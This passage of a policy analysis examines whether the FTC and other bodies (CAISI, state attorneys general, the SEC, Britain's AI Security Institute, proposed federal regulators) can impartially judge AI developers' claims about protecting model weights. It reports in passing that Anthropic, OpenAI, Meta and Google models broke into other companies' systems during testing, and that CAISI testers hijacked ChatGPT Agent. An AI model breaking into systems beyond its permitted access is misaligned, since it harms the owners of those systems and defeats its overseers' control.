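The first evidence on impartiality is that Ferguson now deals with the same companies in two roles. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. An executive order had just told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The force's four leaders are Ferguson, intelligence director Jay Clayton, personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no budget or statutory authority.

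As FTC chairman, Ferguson is supposed to decide, based on the evidence, whether Anthropic or OpenAI deceived its customers, but he also helps carry out the president's policy towards both companies as a leader of the Force. He told senators in April that he discusses "policy questions" with White House advisers. Those questions are very hard to separate from particular cases when the policy concerns a handful of companies and he is investigating two of them.

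On October 9, the Force's leaders issued a statement on the incidents Anthropic had just reported to them, which they described as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Curi and colleagues note that the statement didn't specify any consequences for companies that disobeyed. Ferguson is the only one of the four leaders who runs a law enforcement agency, and his agency sent out its demands five days later.

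The timing was probably less bad than it looks, because the FTC had already made known on September 30 that demands would come within weeks. The word "fraudulent" is a bigger problem, because Ferguson put his name to it before his agency had compelled any documents, and he may later have to vote on whether Anthropic deceived anyone. In *Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), an appeals court threw out an FTC decision because the chairman had taken part after giving a speech that suggested he had prejudged the case. Ferguson could reply that he was describing facts Anthropic had reported itself, and that visa forms have nothing to do with what the company told its customers. That reply is reasonable, but he needs it only because he holds more than one job.

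The Force's reporting system creates another difficulty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a channel for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A developer that discovered an attempt to steal its weights would then report it to a body whose leaders include the head of the agency investigating that developer. Its lawyers would probably want to read the report first and remove anything that sounded like an admission, so the government would hear about the attack later and in less detail.

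Ferguson's second job could, however, make the FTC more competent in one respect. Clayton and Michael oversee people who know what foreign intelligence services can do. If the Force lent the FTC some cleared specialists, its staff might be able to judge claims about state-level attackers. But the FTC would then depend on the Pentagon for that expertise, and the Pentagon has been in court against Anthropic since the spring.

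### The White House accord

Ferguson was also present when AI leaders signed a one-page safety accord at the White House on September 29. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline. Trump has called it "morally binding", and after the signing he spoke in favour of letting the industry regulate itself.

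News of the FTC's investigation the next day went against that message. This could be a sign that Ferguson was following the evidence and not the president's mood. The White House may also have wanted both a friendly public accord and an investigation in reserve in case the companies strayed. Officials gave the story to a newspaper, which suggests that somebody in the administration was happy for people to know about the investigation.

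If a signatory falsely told customers that it complied with the accord, the FTC could treat the statement like any other false claim and use the accord as evidence. Ferguson would then have to judge whether the company had kept a promise that he saw it make to the president.

### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, he called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by June the government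 had blacklisted the company twice, Fortune (2026) reports.

Two courts have reached different results on the Pentagon's action, partly because they applied different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, along with an order that kept military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. She also doubted that the government's security worries were sincere, partly because it was using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

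On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold a second designation, made under a law on federal purchasing. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

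Neither ruling is about the FTC, but in Judge Lin's view this administration has already punished Anthropic for what it said. The president who ordered agencies to drop the company can now fire Ferguson at will. Michael, who helps lead the Force with Ferguson, posted in September that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk". But officials differ in their attitudes to the company. The day before Michael's post, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together", and the Energy Department and the Federal Communications Commission have kept using or ordering Claude.

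### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company didn't name Trump and said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. It included the FTC's inquiry among its open disputes with Washington.

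The FTC sent its demands for testimony the same day. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that this appeared to confirm the warning. An FTC spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but named only Anthropic. By choosing to name Anthropic, the spokesperson gave investors unwelcome news about the company on the day it was trying to sell them shares.

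The warning itself proves little. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings because investors may sue over an omission, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings about government policy are routine. Anthropic also benefits if people come to see any future accusation as political, and a company that had misled its customers would have the same incentive to include the warning.

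### The innocent explanation

This investigation is easy to explain without politics, because the companies' models broke into other people's computers. A consumer protection agency that ignored this would look negligent, and a critic could have accused the FTC of protecting an industry the president wanted to please. Trump's opponents were also worried. In August, House Democrats pressed both companies for answers about their rogue agents, so it is hard to argue that only a partisan would have wanted an investigation.

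The best evidence on this side is that OpenAI received a demand of about the same length on the same day. Its spokesperson told Axios that it would "engage constructively". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, adds that eight states sued OpenAI that Wednesday under their own consumer protection laws. No president can fire a state attorney general. Putting Anthropic's main rival through the same process would be an odd way for the FTC to punish Anthropic. The FTC could have included OpenAI as cover, but this kind of argument can explain away any fact.

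The comparison with other developers reflects worse on the FTC. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also got into real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). But by late October, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI companies known to have received document demands. The FTC may have started with the two that had disclosed the most serious incidents, and the unnamed individuals who received demands may work for Google or Meta. On what is public so far, the innocent explanation accounts well for why the FTC is investigating, but less well for how it has publicised the investigation.

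### What would tell the explanations apart

| What to watch | Would suggest ordinary enforcement | Would suggest political targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives demands | Google and Meta, with questions about their own incidents | Mainly Anthropic, despite similar incidents elsewhere |
| What investigators ask for | Test settings, logs, transcripts, advertising | Lobbying plans, political donations, contacts with journalists |
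| Effect of a truce with the White House | The investigation carries on | The FTC drops it within weeks and gives no reason |
| Effect of a new quarrel | No change in pace | Wider demands within days |
| How the case ends | Similar terms for similar conduct, with the false claims identified | Harsher terms for Anthropic, or years of silence |

A settlement between Anthropic and the Pentagon would deserve as much scrutiny as their dispute. If the FTC closed its case after such a settlement, the company would be relieved and few people would complain, but customers would not know whether its security claims were true.

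The public may learn what the FTC demanded before the investigation ends. If either company, or METR, petitions the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand, FTC rules generally make the petition public, and petitioners normally attach the demand. Readers could then see whether the agency asked for network logs or for a list of political donations, and whether the people who wrote the questions were familiar with AI agents' transcripts. OpenAI's promise to cooperate makes a petition from that company less likely. Anthropic has taken the Pentagon to court twice, but it may prefer to avoid a third dispute with the government while it is selling shares.

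## Could another body judge these claims better, or help the FTC do it?

No other body could simply replace the FTC. The federal offices that know most about AI models and foreign spies also answer to the president, and they can't punish a company for a false claim. State attorneys general and private investors can sue and don't answer to the president, but most would have to hire experts. Some of these bodies could still supply skills the FTC lacks, or act when it doesn't.

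| Body | Competence | Impartiality | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Strong on AI models, less proven on guarding weights | The president controls it | None; companies cooperate by choice |
| Intelligence agencies | Best on state-level attackers | The president controls them | None under consumer law |
| State attorneys general | Uneven | Free of the president, but mostly elected partisans | Can sue over false claims |
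| Securities and Exchange Commission | Some experience with security cases | The president can remove its members | Can sue over false statements to investors |
| Private investors | Whatever experts they hire | Free of the president, but they want money | Can sue if they have lost money |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong on AI models | Free of the president, but under British ministers | None |

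### The Commerce Department's AI testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose computer security standards many companies use. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

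CAISI has found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI's testers had combined two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent to take control of the computer the agent was using, and that the attack worked about half the time. The FTC does not mention such skill in attacking systems in its public descriptions of its technologists. But hijacking an agent is a different task from judging whether a foreign intelligence service could copy a model's weights from a data centre.

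CAISI is also small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number.

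CAISI can't demand documents or question engineers under oath. Developers let it test their models partly because it can't punish them, and they would probably share less if its testers passed what they learned to FTC lawyers. So it would be safer for CAISI to give the FTC general advice than to share a particular company's secrets.

That advice could be very useful where experts disagree about how much evidence a security claim needs. CAISI could publish a description of what a serious test at RAND's SL4 involves, including what access the testers need, how long they should have, and which systems the developer must let them test. FTC staff could then compare a developer's red-team report with that description and see what was missing.

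CAISI is no more independent than the FTC. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) puts it under the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire. When CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted it as proof of American dominance in AI. Outsiders could at least check that evaluation, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat a test of its defences.

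The administration's reviews of new models are even less open. President Trump set them up as voluntary in a June 2026 executive order, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the government hadn't published the framework behind it. If a developer advertised that its model had passed this review, customers couldn't tell whether the reviewers had looked at weight security.

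### Borrowing from the intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign governments' networks and helps defend American ones, so it knows better than any consultant what a state-level attacker can do. The FBI investigates break-ins and sometimes tells a company that foreign hackers are in its network before the company notices. Neither agency enforces consumer law.

The law gives the FTC a way to get their help. Section 8 of the 1914 FTC Act requires government departments to give the Commission records about a company and lend it staff "when directed by the President". The White House could therefore send or withhold specialists depending on whether it wanted to hurt or protect a developer. Agencies also lend each other staff by ordinary agreement, but the President can fire their leaders too, as Trump did with the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April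 2025.

Borrowing staff through Ferguson's White House task force would do little to reassure anyone about impartiality unless those staff reported to the FTC's case team and not to the task force.

Secret intelligence would help the FTC most as a lead. Suppose the NSA knows that a foreign service gets into data centres through a flaw in one brand of server. A technologist with a security clearance could ask the developer for the logs from those servers. If the logs showed a break-in, the FTC could rely on them in its complaint without mentioning the NSA.

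It is much harder to use secret intelligence as proof. The Classified Information Procedures Act, which sets rules for handling secrets at trial, covers only criminal cases. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence. That case concerned national security, where courts defer heavily to the president. A court might be less willing to let an agency withhold evidence from a company it accused of false advertising.

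Using secret evidence to clear a developer would be worse than using it to accuse one, because a cleared developer would have no reason to challenge the finding. If the FTC announced that classified evidence supported a developer's claim that it can stop foreign spies, no judge would see that evidence, and customers would have to trust two sets of officials whom the president can fire.

The intelligence agencies also have their own interests. An agency that discovers a theft may prefer to watch the thief, and publishing the discovery could expose its source. Some agencies want to use the developers' models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

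### What California and New York require

The president can't fire state attorneys general, and every state has a consumer protection law they can use against false advertising, often with fines for a first offence. Several states now also have laws specifically for frontier developers.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must also follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days.

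The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, a test fairly close to the FTC's substantiation rule.

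California's SB 53 avoids two of the FTC's problems. An FTC lawyer might struggle to show that a sentence in a safety framework mattered to any customer, but California's attorney general doesn't have to show that. The state also doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable buyer would have understood, because breaking a promise in the framework can itself be a violation. For example, if a developer's framework says that two people approve every request for the model's weights and an administrator skips that step, the state can sue over the failure to follow the framework.

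But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for security. A developer can comply by accurately describing weak protection, and it has a reason to keep its framework vague, because a vaguer one is harder to violate. It may also redact details to protect its security, as long as it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the originals for five years. The attorney general could demand those originals but would need someone with the expertise to understand them.

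SB 53's incident reporting has a larger gap. The law counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them for its own research, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report the theft, even if the developer knew about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and they passed the changes in 2026. Like California's law, the amended act requires developers to publish a framework that covers weight security and bans false statements about the framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation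 and $3 million for later ones.

New York's main advantage is that the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers since 2017. Companies must certify to the department every year that they comply with its rules, and in 2021 it fined National Securities Corporation $3 million, partly for a false certification. Its examiners are used to comparing what a company says about its security with what it does, but they have less experience with companies that foreign intelligence services are eager to steal from.

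State attorneys general can have political motives too. Most are elected, and many hope to become governor. A Democrat might pursue a developer because it was close to Trump, or a Republican might pursue one because it had quarrelled with him. But a court would test the accusation if the company fought it, and a case brought by attorneys general from both parties would offer some of the reassurance that the FTC's bipartisan votes used to give.

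The federal government may try to stop the states. But the FTC's proposed policy statement is about state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs, and requiring companies to describe how they store model weights doesn't change any output.

### Shareholders and the SEC

Securities law has applied to what Anthropic tells investors about security since the company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that it knew the statement was false. For statements made elsewhere, such as on its website, investors must show intent or recklessness.

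The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, has already brought a case about a security claim and a state-level attacker. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to get into US government networks. The attack became public in December 2020. SolarWinds had claimed in a "Security Statement" on its website that it used strong passwords and carefully controlled access. In 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of security, alleging that their internal messages showed the statement was false.

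In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement go ahead. He dismissed the claims over press releases and blog posts, which he considered puffery. For the surviving claim, the SEC needed only to compare the statement with what employees knew about the company's controls. It didn't have to prove that better passwords would have stopped Russian intelligence.

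The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, citing its discretion. Many security professionals had disliked the case from the start, partly because it made their jobs riskier, so politics may not explain the decision. No court will decide in this case whether the statement was false. SEC commissioners have no better protection from the president than FTC commissioners do.

Private investors had also sued SolarWinds and settled in 2022 for $26 million. A change of president doesn't end a private lawsuit. But investors usually can't get a company's internal documents until a judge has let their complaint proceed, so they depend heavily on former employees and leaks. They must also have lost money. If a foreign government steals a developer's weights and nobody finds out, the share price doesn't fall and no shareholder has a claim.

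Once a company is public, SEC rules require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model was immaterial, so this rule is stronger than SB 53's reporting duty. However, the US attorney general, who also works for the president, can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

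Securities law would probably make Anthropic more careful in its claims. It might also make the company say less, since its lawyers can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by replacing a specific promise with a warning that any defence may fail.

### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more staff and money than CAISI appears to. It has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading American models, sometimes before their release, and the US president has no say in who runs it. But it can't compel a developer to show it anything. Most of its published work is about what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, not about how companies store weights.

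British ministers control the institute, and they want AI companies to invest in Britain. The government signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The institute's access to models also depends partly on Washington. Conner lists as an open question whether the administration's review system prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The British agency with legal power is the Competition and Markets Authority. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself that a company has misled consumers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, a much greater threat than anything the FTC can do about a first offence. With the institute's technical advice, it could credibly judge some security claims made to British consumers. But British regulators also face political pressure. In January 2025, ministers pushed out the authority's chairman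 because they wanted more emphasis on growth.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

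| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines developers | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Models must meet government safety standards |
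| Status in December 2026 | Revised in November | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act's original version has the most detailed published provisions on model weights. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework that covers the cybersecurity of their weights, follow it, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Any unauthorised access to weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Much of the rest of the bill comes from state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows by comparing them with an earlier federal draft.

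The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan changed that clause and the official in charge. The blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* had criticised the July version for giving the new office no budget, no special hiring authority, almost no power to charge fees, and only 180 days to write its main rules. Such an office would have started with the same staffing problem as the FTC.

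The SAFE AI Act would do the most to improve technical competence. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices for a year will hear about problems an FTC investigator might never think to ask about, such as a muted alarm or a forgotten backup server. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the bill would ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But evaluators who work alongside a developer's engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do. Most of the bill's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

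The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts depend on private auditors, but it isn't clear what those auditors would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a similar plan from OpenAI relies on methods that "do not yet exist", including for third-party audits. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The FTC could demand the resulting reports, which would be useful if the auditors examine weight security but not if they only confirm that policies exist.

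This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next one, which Democrats will control. Senator Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, also favours a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Trump could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

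### Could Congress protect a new regulator from the president?

A new regulator that enforces the law probably couldn't be made independent of the president. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the courts would almost certainly strike down a limit on the president's power to fire officials who can fine companies or block their models. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, as the three proposals do, doesn't avoid the problem, because the commerce secretary has always served at the president's pleasure and, as the department's only head, has no colleagues who might dissent. The new regulator would start out behind the FTC on impartiality.

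Congress has more freedom with a body that only investigates and reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove can't execute the law, so the GAO couldn't accuse a developer of deception. But it has a legal right to see most agencies' records. Congress could ask it to read the files of security cases that the FTC had closed and report whether the evidence supported the FTC's decisions. The GAO would need some experienced security engineers for this, though fewer than an agency that ran the investigations.

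The president can't fire private auditors, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would license them as verification organisations. A firm that could lose its licence has a reason to avoid annoying the department. Developers would also pay the firms that audit them, as companies under FTC orders pay their assessors. Under the July version of the bill, the GAO would report every year on whether these firms are independent of the AI industry. It would make sense for those reports to cover independence from the government as well.

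Court review would mostly protect developers. Under the July version, the commerce secretary would have to justify an emergency order against a model at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Nobody could appeal if the secretary did nothing. However, the bill requires a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the secretary within 72 hours, which would leave a dated record of the warning. Congress would receive each emergency order and a twice-yearly report on how the secretary had used the power. The reports would be more useful against favouritism if they also had to list the warnings that led to no order.

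Having several enforcers is a better protection against leniency. The July version would let state attorneys general opt in to receive audit reports and sue over violations. If the Commerce Department ignored a bad audit of a company the president liked, a state attorney general could sue on the basis of the same audit. Receiving the audits would also reduce the expertise states need, because reading an auditor's findings takes less skill than producing them. But the summary suggests that states would get only the redacted report, and developers are most likely to redact the most important findings about weight security. States would need a secure way to read the full version, perhaps at the developer's offices.

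If a dozen states investigated the same claim, developers would have to repeat some work and might face contradictory demands. Each state that kept a copy of the evidence would also give foreign spies another place to steal it from. States could limit both problems by letting one or two of them lead, as they often do in large consumer cases.

Published evidence for companies' security claims would help all of these enforcers. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether AI companies keep their security commitments. Full red-team reports would be too dangerous to publish, but a developer could safely disclose who tested its defences, for how long, with what access, and which systems were off limits.

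The FTC could do something similar without a new law. It sometimes publishes a letter when it closes an investigation. In a case about model weights, the letter could list which claims the staff examined, what kinds of evidence they read, and what they did not examine. A sentence such as "Staff did not assess whether the company could stop a foreign intelligence service" would not help anyone steal the weights, and it would keep customers from mistaking a closed case for proof that the weights were safe.
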